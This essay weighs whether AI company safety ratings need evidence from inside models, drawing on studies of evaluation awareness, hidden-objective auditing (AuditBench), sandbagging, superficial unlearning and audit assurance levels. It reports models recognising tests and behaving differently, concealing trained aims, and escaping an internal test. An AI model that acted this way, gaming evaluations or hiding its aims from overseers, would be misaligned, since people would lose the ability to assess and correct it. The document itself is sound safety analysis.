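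The 2027 date is a more serious problem than the word "most". According to AI Lab Watch, companies should plan for the possibility that dangerous abilities appear soon and that safety turns out to be hard. A tool that Anthropic hopes to have in 2027 can't support a decision about a model it releases in 2026, so the company needs a plan that works without the tool.

Of the three objections, the one about setting is the most convincing when the danger comes from people. A model may compute much the same thing when a vaccine researcher and a terrorist ask the same question about a virus, so its activations may not show which answer will lead to harm. Activations also provide little evidence of whether a lonely user is becoming dependent on a chatbot, or whether an officer will check a target that a model has suggested. A reviewer made a related criticism of relying on alignment. Some of the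 largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably happened because models were too willing to please their users or do what they were told.

However, activations depend on everything in the model's input, including the system prompt, the conversation and tool results, so it goes too far to say that interpretability ignores the setting "by construction". A company that monitored activations during real use would capture that much of the setting, though not who the user is or what happens afterwards. The model's own aims are a large part of what a company needs to know to assess the danger of losing control of it, so studying its internals makes more sense for that danger than for misuse.

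The panel was also sceptical of chain-of-thought monitoring, and the Institute quotes one criticism that it is "untrustworthy". That criticism is in tension with the case against interpretability. If companies can't trust what a model writes about its reasoning, they have one less way to find out what it is trying to do, so evidence from its activations becomes more valuable.

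## What can evidence from inside a model show that documents and tests cannot?

Good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test. Suppose that one in ten models like Tarn-4 has a hidden dangerous aim. Models without such an aim pass Tarn Systems' safety test 95% of the time, while those with a dangerous aim pass 20% of the time if they don't recognise the test. If none of them recognise it, a pass lowers the chance that Tarn-4 has a dangerous aim from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose that models with dangerous aims recognise the test 80% of the time and always behave well when they do. They then pass 84% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%, although the model's answers look just as good.

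### How often models recognise tests

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways Britain's AI Security Institute measures this evaluation awareness. Researchers can search a model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being in a test. They can also give the model transcripts of past conversations and ask which ones come from tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used the second method on 12 models. They collected 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have emerged naturally. A record's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The researchers calculated how often a random test record would score higher than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The 12 models' results ranged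 from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

These scores measure whether a model can spot a test when someone asks. It may not consider the question otherwise, so researchers also count unprompted remarks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. The two models' figures come from different tests, so the lower one for Opus 4.7 doesn't show that the problem has shrunk.

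A model's remarks about being tested set only a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, though their behavior does not clearly suggest that they are unaware of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model's remarks in tests with those in real use to see whether the tests are realistic, and acknowledges that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware.

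OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, reports that the company's stronger models detect artificial tests more easily. A new generation of models can therefore detect a test that the previous one did not. The signs they detect are inconsistent responses from tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

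Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar real sessions of Codex, the company's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions, but all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

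The likely reason is that the models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly worked out that they were supposed to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions and ignored it.

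An earlier study by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found the opposite effect. The researchers trained models such as o3 not to scheme, and deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reported that they also showed that recognising a test caused models to scheme less. Since the training had made the models more aware of their situation, part of the improvement may have come from recognising the test. A rater therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by lowering every score, because the error can go either way.

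The same doubt applies to OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its earlier model Sol. A commentary, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, points out that Astra is highly aware of tests, and that OpenAI has shown only that it scores higher on them.

### Suppressing the recognition

Researchers with access to a model's internals can investigate whether the model would have behaved just as well if it hadn't recognised the test. They start by recording activations during tests and real conversations and finding a direction that separates the two, much as in the film-review example. Li and colleagues cite one study that did this with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and another that found a similar signal in four families of open-weight models.

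The researchers then remove that direction from the activations, or push the activations the opposite way, while the model takes the test again. Several studies, including work that Anthropic reported in the system card for Sonnet 4.5, have found that this changes safety-relevant behaviour. The check was particularly useful for Sonnet 4.5 because the model's remarks about tests had become four times as common during training, and better values and better recognition of tests would produce the same improvement in its scores.

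For example, suppose Tarn-4 does something harmful in 10 of 1,000 test runs. When Tarn's researchers suppress the direction linked to recognizing tests, the number rises to 60. Any disturbance to a model's activations can make it behave oddly, so as a control they push the activations equally far in a random direction, which produces 20 harmful runs. The disturbance itself therefore probably accounts for 10 of the extra 50 harmful runs, and the loss of test recognition for the other 40. This makes 5% a better estimate of the rate in real use, and a system card that gave only the original 1% would be accurate but badly misleading.

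Anthropic's "realism-steering deception check" on Opus 4.7 may have been a test of this kind.

Anthropic has also built a tool that translates activations into sentences. According to Menéame's *Autocodificadores del Lenguaje Natural*, the translations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview represented their situation as a test more often than their outputs indicated. A rater would most like to know this and can't learn it from a transcript. But a translation can be wrong, so it is better treated as a lead for further experiments than as a record of what the model computed.

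Companies can look for the same problem without examining the model's activations, as Hsu and Arnesen did by comparing tests with real use. That comparison needs records of real use, which a company mostly gets after release. Companies can use simulations instead, but OpenAI found that models can recognise a simulation, even one based on real conversations, if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. The main advantage of checking the activations is that a company can do it before anyone outside has used the model.

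Even with these methods, Anthropic may underestimate how consistently its models recognise tests. It acknowledged this in its 2026 risk report, Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also said that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make a dangerous model look harmless.

Evidence from inside a model can also show that a safeguard is superficial. Some developers use "unlearning", a kind of training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and then check the result with a set of questions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined open-weight models that other researchers had trained this way to remove knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The model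 gets a low score on the questions either way, but if the knowledge is still there, someone who downloads the weights may be able to recover it.

### Searching for a hidden aim

Anthropic ran the best-known experiment on whether investigators can find an aim that a model conceals (Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). The researchers gave a model the aim of reward hacking, partly by using invented documents, and then trained it not to reveal that aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

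The experiment shows that people can uncover an aim that a model has learned to hide, which no rater could do by reading company policies. It is weaker evidence for white-box access in particular, because training data also helped. A team might have failed with the activations alone, and outsiders rarely see a developer's training data.

The experiment also introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the model's internals. An investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out things it has learned not to reveal as an assistant. However, in a separate 2025 experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

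Four teams and one model are too few to show which tools work best, so Sheshadri and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, compared tools on 56 models. They trained each one, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They made four versions for each behaviour, using either example conversations or invented documents to teach it, and either a weaker or a stronger kind of training against confessing it.

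An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 did the investigating. It could always chat with the model, and in most trials it had one extra tool. It finished with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every tool. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model continues many raw texts, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
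| Model writes the user's next message, from many prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the first words of many replies | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The top three tools all use a second model to write a wide variety of prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

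White-box tools helped with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. But with the models that had stronger training against confessing, the agent did 3 to 4 points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. Pushing activations towards honesty hurt its performance most, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

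One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into patterns called features, which researchers try to label. It succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in words, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, but making that model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in nearly every run.

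The agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder correctly pointed to features about programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest investigator available in December 2026, and a better one might get more out of the same tools. The test may also have been too easy, because Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour with narrow training, which can leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually.

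These results are a good reason not to assume that white-box evidence is better just because it comes from inside the model. But they don't settle whether it is better when a model can tell that it is being tested. The researchers trained their models not to confess, which is different from behaving well whenever a situation looks like a test. Black-box tools work when some prompt brings out the hidden behaviour, and a model that recognised every prompt as a test might never show it.

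### How well can researchers read a model?

Leading researchers disagree about how reliable interpretability tools can become. Dario Amodei's goal is for them to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now favours partial methods, which are far less ambitious. Its leader, Neel Nanda, argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably detect deceptive AI.

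The field's history gives some reason for modesty. Researchers first hoped that each neuron, a small unit that produces one number, would stand for one concept, but they found that some individual neurons responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts because they have fewer neurons than concepts to represent.

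Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate the concepts again. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams used them to map the same model and got conflicting results, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. When researchers used the maps for practical work such as lie detection, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

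Nick Cammarata, who helped establish the idea of superposition and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the idea was mostly a mistake. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron simply detects a V shape. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, he and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL.

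The improvement is smaller than these numbers suggest because they aren't directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything*. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The margin of error for that sample is only about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on this and on how many of a neuron's weak responses he includes.

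Nanda thinks the essay's definition is too loose. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

Cammarata and his colleagues produced stronger evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced them with simulations based on the descriptions. The simulations repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Some neurons still had several unrelated meanings.

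A description of a neuron can be 95% accurate and still be a poor detector of rare events. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and its description leads to the right prediction 95% of the time whether the neuron fires or not. Out of 10,000 passages, the description would flag about 509, and the neuron would fire on fewer than 10 of those. If a company monitored for a rare kind of deception this way, nearly all its alerts would be false alarms.

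Anthropic's research supports the view that neurons are more understandable than most researchers had thought. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but contributes the name "John" for both. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so researchers may not always need to train a second network to find such features.

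The practical gains are modest so far. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in open-weight models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Larger models may also take more work to understand, even if each neuron is clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose about twentyfold. Those neurons also act in combination. Nanda gives a deliberately absurd example in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together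 with one for socks.

The autumn findings make Amodei's goal somewhat more plausible, but they mostly measure how many parts of a model people can describe, and his goal concerns how many of its problems people can find. AuditBench comes closer to measuring how many problems can be found. Its best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, found 58% of fairly simple implanted behaviours when given ten guesses. Reliable detection by 2027 would require a large improvement in very little time. A company would also still have to act on what it found, as one of the Index's reviewers objected.

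### When a search finds nothing

Every model in the auditing experiments had something to find. A company that examines a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden aim, and finding none is much less informative than finding one. Suppose again that one model in ten has a dangerous aim, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of such aims, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to 4.5%. The agent's average success rate on the hardest models in AuditBench was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean result lowers the chance only to 8%.

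Even these figures overstate the agent's success, because only one of its ten guesses had to be right. In a real audit, nobody could have told it which one was.

A clean result also covers only what the investigators knew how to look for. If researchers understood all but 2–4% of the poles in a network of a million neurons, with two poles per neuron, they would still have 40,000 to 80,000 left to explain. The percentage doesn't show whether any of those are dangerous.

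Other researchers can check the work on Qwen and Llama, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models and their agent. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 or its translations of Mythos Preview's activations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders also don't know whether the neuron methods work on closed models with secret designs.

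## Can a company be rated without evidence from inside its models?

Whether a rater needs evidence from inside a company's models depends on what the rater is claiming. The claim might be that the company has sound rules, that it follows them, that its models behave safely in situations someone has tested, or that they would also behave safely in untested ones. These claims need very different evidence, but a reader who sees only Anthropic's C+ could reasonably take it to mean any of them.

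### What each claim needs

Suppose Tarn Systems has a rule that it won't release a model unless the safeguards block 99% of harmful requests. A rater can judge whether the rule is sound without looking inside Tarn's models, given the text and enough expertise to know whether 99% is a sensible figure. Even if the rule required a scan of the model's activations for deceptive aims, researchers could use open-weight models to test whether such scans work. SaferAI's scores come closest to judging whether a rule is sound, although they measure whether a promise is present and specific more than whether it would work.

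To judge whether Tarn follows its rule, a rater needs the test results from before the launch, the record of who approved it, and interviews with staff who were there. This evidence is in Tarn's files and its employees' memories, not in its models' weights. Public documents can show that a company broke a promise, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card, but they are weak evidence that a company kept one, because the company chooses what to publish. The main technical check is that the model the auditors examined is the one customers get. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest using statistical signatures of the models for this.

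Black-box access is enough to show that Tarn's models behave safely in tests, provided an independent tester chooses the tests and runs them on the product customers get. This claim covers only what the models did during the tests, and their answers show that. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least black-box access, partly because a system's answers are guaranteed to be faithful to how it would behave in practice. That guarantee goes too far, because models can now recognise tests.

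A claim about untested situations is much harder to support. Suppose Tarn-4 passes all of 1,000 tests. A model that failed 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing that (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so Tarn can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 0.3%. But if people have 10 million conversations a day with Tarn-4, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 30,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conversations, and they aren't, because testers can't know what people will ask next year.

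Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Those assumptions have to connect the cases that people tested with the cases they didn't. Sometimes a model's lack of ability provides that connection. If testers can't get a model to break into a well-defended network even after retraining it for the task, it probably won't do so for a customer either. Retraining requires access to the weights, or a service that retrains the model for the tester, but the tester doesn't need to understand what the weights represent.

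This argument gets weaker as models become more capable, because there are fewer harmful things they can't do. For a highly capable model, a claim of safety has to rest on something else, such as knowledge of the model's aims. Interpretability would be most useful here, but the AuditBench results suggest that it isn't reliable enough yet. Nobody can currently fully support a claim that a highly capable model would behave safely in untested situations, even with access to its internals.

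### The case for rating companies on process

Somebody who thinks that raters can manage without model internals might argue as follows:

1. A company rating should identify which developers handle danger responsibly. It doesn't have to certify any particular model.
2. Companies replace their models every few months, while their rules, staff and ways of making decisions last longer.
3. A company with good processes will look for dangerous flaws by whatever methods work, including interpretability, and will act on what it finds.
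4. A rater therefore has to check the process but doesn't have to repeat the work.
5. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power face catastrophic risks too, and they rely heavily on checking processes.

The first two premises are reasonable, and the poor performance of some interpretability tools strengthens the argument. A rater who demanded white-box results today might reward a company for using tools that did worse than ordinary chat on the hardest models in AuditBench.

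The regulation of airline pilots is probably the best precedent. Regulators license pilots without understanding how their brains produce decisions. They require simulator tests, limit working hours, normally require two pilots in an airliner's cockpit, and investigate accidents. Because pilots know that a simulator session is a test, many airlines also analyse data recorded on ordinary flights. AI models may likewise detect that they are being tested. Flying is very safe even though all of this evidence about pilots concerns process and behaviour.

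Regulators have centuries of experience with human beings and decades of records on how licensed pilots behave. They lack comparable experience with a new generation of AI models, so good test results are weaker evidence about those models than good simulator results are about a pilot.

Aviation and nuclear regulators also do much more than read documents. Manufacturers have to show that an airliner's wings can bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Engineers understand why metal breaks, so they can extrapolate from that test to flights that nobody has tested. Nuclear inspectors go into the plants. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. They mainly check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons, rather than that reactors are safe, but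 their work shows that outsiders can examine very sensitive sites. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts the American government's crash tests of cars with its treatment of AI companies, which it has largely trusted to police themselves.

These industries are therefore a good precedent for judging companies by their processes if the rater can inspect the company and test its products. Most AI raters have to rely on published documents, so the precedent applies poorly to them.

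The premise that good processes will find dangerous flaws is the weakest. Suppose Tarn and a careless competitor each have a 10% chance that their next model has a hidden dangerous aim, and each cancels the release if it finds one. Suppose also that the best available tests catch only 5% of such aims. Tarn runs every test, while the competitor skips half and catches only 2.5%. Tarn then has a 9.5% chance of releasing a dangerous model, and the competitor has a 9.75% chance. Tarn deserves a far better grade for its process, but the public is hardly any safer with Tarn. If the tests caught 80% of such aims, the chances would be 2% for Tarn and 6% for the competitor, and the difference in grades would reflect an important difference in safety.

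### The case that process isn't enough

The opposing argument has these steps:

1. People want a safety rating to tell them whether a company's models are likely to cause serious harm.
2. The worst harm could come in situations that nobody tested.
3. Behaviour in tests is a poor guide to those situations when models recognise tests.
4. Careful procedures don't help if none of them can detect a hidden dangerous aim.
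5. Only evidence from a model's internals could reveal such an aim before release.
6. A rating without that evidence therefore can't tell people what they want to know.

The premise about procedures is the strongest part of the argument, and the example of Tarn and its competitor supports it. The premise about tests is also fairly strong. A model that recognises a test can look worse or better than it is, but a measurement is still unreliable when the direction of its error is unknown.

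The argument is less convincing about where harm comes from, because many of the serious incidents so far had little to do with hidden aims. Better procedures might have led OpenAI to warn the police about the user who later killed eight people, but a scan of the model's activations would not have. Claude models broke into real systems during tests after a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and a process rating could also pick up that kind of error.

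A hidden aim may be detectable without examining a model's internals. Black-box tools did better than white-box ones in AuditBench, and training data helped the teams in Anthropic's auditing experiment. A company can also reduce the harm from an aim it hasn't detected, for example by limiting what a model can do without human approval. A rater can assess those limits from documents and tests.

Process and behavioural evidence can support a useful rating for misuse and ordinary negligence, but it is a weak basis for rating the danger that a capable model is hiding its aims. Interpretability can't yet make up the difference, so a rater who gave a company an A for controlling that danger would be guessing, however good the company's documents were.

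### Companies whose models anyone can inspect

A company can get a poor safety rating even when outsiders have access to its models' internals. DeepSeek and Mistral release the weights of their best models, so any group with enough computing power can examine them, retrain them or search them for hidden aims. Both companies got an F in the AI Safety Index in July 2026, with DeepSeek scoring 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. The top three places went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which keep the weights of their best models secret.

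The grades are mostly defensible, because inspecting a model's weights would answer few of the Index's questions. The weights of DeepSeek's V4 don't show who in the company can stop a release or what happens to an employee who objects to one, and they contain no record of the company's own safety tests. Researchers can inspect V4, but until they have searched it thoroughly for hidden aims, the public has little more evidence about its aims than about those of a closed model.

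Open weights also make it harder for a company to promise that its model will behave safely in untested situations. Anyone can retrain V4, so a promise from DeepSeek would have to cover versions it never made. Even a perfect scan of the original would reveal little about a copy that criminals had trained to stop refusing requests.

Mistral objects that the Index doesn't suit its approach. The strongest version of this objection is probably that a developer of open-weight models can't use some of the safeguards a good safety programme normally includes. Once people have a copy of a model on their own computers, Mistral can't monitor what they do with it, close their accounts or withdraw the model after finding a flaw. Mistral will therefore score lower on an index designed around those safeguards because of its business model.

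Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said he was "very disappointed" by Mistral's result, especially since Europe had been a leader in AI safety, NDTV reported. His complaint that Mistral ignored the survey is fair, but it doesn't address whether the indicators suit open models. The institute advises Mistral to publish a safety framework and a governance structure, engage with existential safety, and improve its weak benchmark results. These recommendations are a better answer because a company can follow all of them and still release its weights. A developer that can't withdraw a model also has more reason to test it thoroughly before release, so being unable to monitor users is a poor excuse for publishing so little about its tests.

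Mistral still has a point about credit, because outsiders can run experiments on its models that they can't run on Claude or GPT, and the Index has no indicator for this alone. The closest indicator covers support for outside researchers. If the four indicators in Existential Safety count equally, raising a company from an F to an A+ on that indicator would add 0.18 points to its overall score. Mistral would then have at most 0.51 and DeepSeek at most 0.65, and both would still fail. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, and both got a D- overall, so a company can release open weights without getting an F.

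The Index mainly measures how well a company can show that it manages danger, so a high grade does not mean that anyone outside the company has looked inside its models. A rating of how easily outsiders can check a company's models for hidden aims would put DeepSeek and Mistral above Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Between public documents and full interpretability

Casper and colleagues describe several kinds of access that give raters more than public documents without requiring them to fully understand a network. With grey-box access, an auditor gets limited information from inside the system, such as the probability that a model gives to each possible next word. Full white-box access adds gradients and lets the auditor retrain the model. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the company built and uses the model, including code, training data, documentation and internal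 test results.

Much of what white-box access adds doesn't depend on interpretability. Gradients indicate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, so an attacker can search systematically instead of guessing. Researchers used an open model to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Retraining can bring out harmful abilities that safety training had suppressed. An auditor with white-box access can also test a model without the filters around it. These methods find more failures, and find them sooner, but they can't show that none remain.

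Interpretability might provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, but if she finds no difference, she may have asked the wrong questions. With access to the model's activations, she can train a classifier on them to tell the two groups apart. If no classifier can do it, the model probably doesn't represent its users' politics and so can't use that information to pander.

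The reasoning is sound, but the reassuring result seems unlikely in practice. A capable chatbot would almost certainly represent something the user just told it, and the classifier would find it. That wouldn't show that the model panders, so the auditor would have to go back to comparing answers or alter the activations to see what changed. A poor classifier can also miss information that the model does represent.

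Outside-the-box access is probably the most valuable kind for rating a company. It is the only kind that lets an auditor check whether the company followed its rules, and it also improves the tests. Suppose Tarn's records show that it tested its safeguards only in English. An auditor who knows this can focus on other languages, while one with complete access to Tarn's weights but no records might take weeks to find the same gap.

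The main objection to deeper access is that secrets could leak. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists the lower risk of leaks as an advantage of black-box access, along with its compatibility with any model design. Casper and colleagues answer that companies can run an auditor's analysis on their own servers without releasing the weights, or invite auditors to work on site under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. These precautions seem adequate for most purposes, since the company's own employees already have similar access and may leave for a competitor. Designing a service that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem, though.

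Max Tegmark and one of the Index's reviewers, David Krueger, co-wrote Casper's paper, which argues that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. The Index's own evidence is mostly documents and other people's benchmark results. The Institute can't force companies to give it access, so this isn't inconsistent, but it is a good reason not to treat the Index as an audit.

### What an auditor can conclude at each level

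Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. They argue that public information is rarely detailed enough to support real assurance, because it seldom includes a test's exact conditions or shows whether the company left out bad results. The paper's many co-authors include Robert Trager, who graded companies for the July 2026 Index, and people who worked on SaferAI's ratings and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

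The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are rough guesses by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out; anything the company conceals | $300,000–600,000 |
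| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, decision records, interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, and the right to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
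| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is obeying agreed limits even if it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit supports a claim about how one system behaved in tests. It doesn't show much about whether the company follows its own rules, because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. Auditors had carried out a few such assessments by January 2026. The AI Safety Index falls short of even this level, because its reviewers neither test the models nor see internal records.

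AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor can say with some confidence that a company followed its rules, but only for the decisions she examined. Suppose Tarn made 40 release decisions and broke its rules in four of them. An auditor who checks ten at random has a 30% chance of missing all four. If Tarn chooses the ten, it can leave out all four. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

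Auditors can first use model internals at AAL-2, to investigate whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Work on internals becomes a major part of the audit at AAL-3, which includes "comprehensive interpretability research". Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027, and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily and soon. The interpretability part of that estimate looks optimistic because the tools are still so unreliable.

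The upper levels mostly make it harder for a company to deceive its auditor, and they protect less against a model that deceives both. An honest company could pass an AAL-4 audit and still have a model with a hidden aim if neither its staff nor the auditors had a method that could detect it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by listing unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3. "Very high assurance" about a company's conduct therefore shouldn't be taken to cover how its models will behave.

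They also warn about "abstraction errors," in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the company. She might approve the public version of a chatbot while employees use a more powerful version with fewer restrictions. Or she might find that a product has excellent protection against misuse without noticing that the company's model weights are easy to steal. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, one of the models that escaped from an internal test was unreleased, so an audit limited to the company's public products would not have covered it.

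### What the rules require of auditors

Europe's code of practice comes closest to requiring access to model internals. Its safety chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their most advanced models for severe risks. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, which includes, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

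"As appropriate" gives companies a lot of discretion. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so a company could argue that measuring hacking skill doesn't require activations. That argument would be harder to make about a test for deception, because the Code also requires methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it fails to find qualified evaluators, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

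The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026 and can request access to models. The Code requires outside evaluators, who test models but don't audit whether the company follows its rules.

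California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Neither requires an outside audit. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

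From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

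The Act doesn't mention giving auditors weights or activations. Whether an auditor could demand them depends on what she needs to judge compliance, and so largely on what the company has promised. If Tarn promises in its framework to scan each new model's activations, she has good grounds to ask for the results, but she probably loses those grounds if Tarn deletes the promise. The Act requires a framework to cover certain subjects, such as the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight, but the company chooses the methods. A company with a vague framework may therefore have an easier audit than one with a demanding framework.

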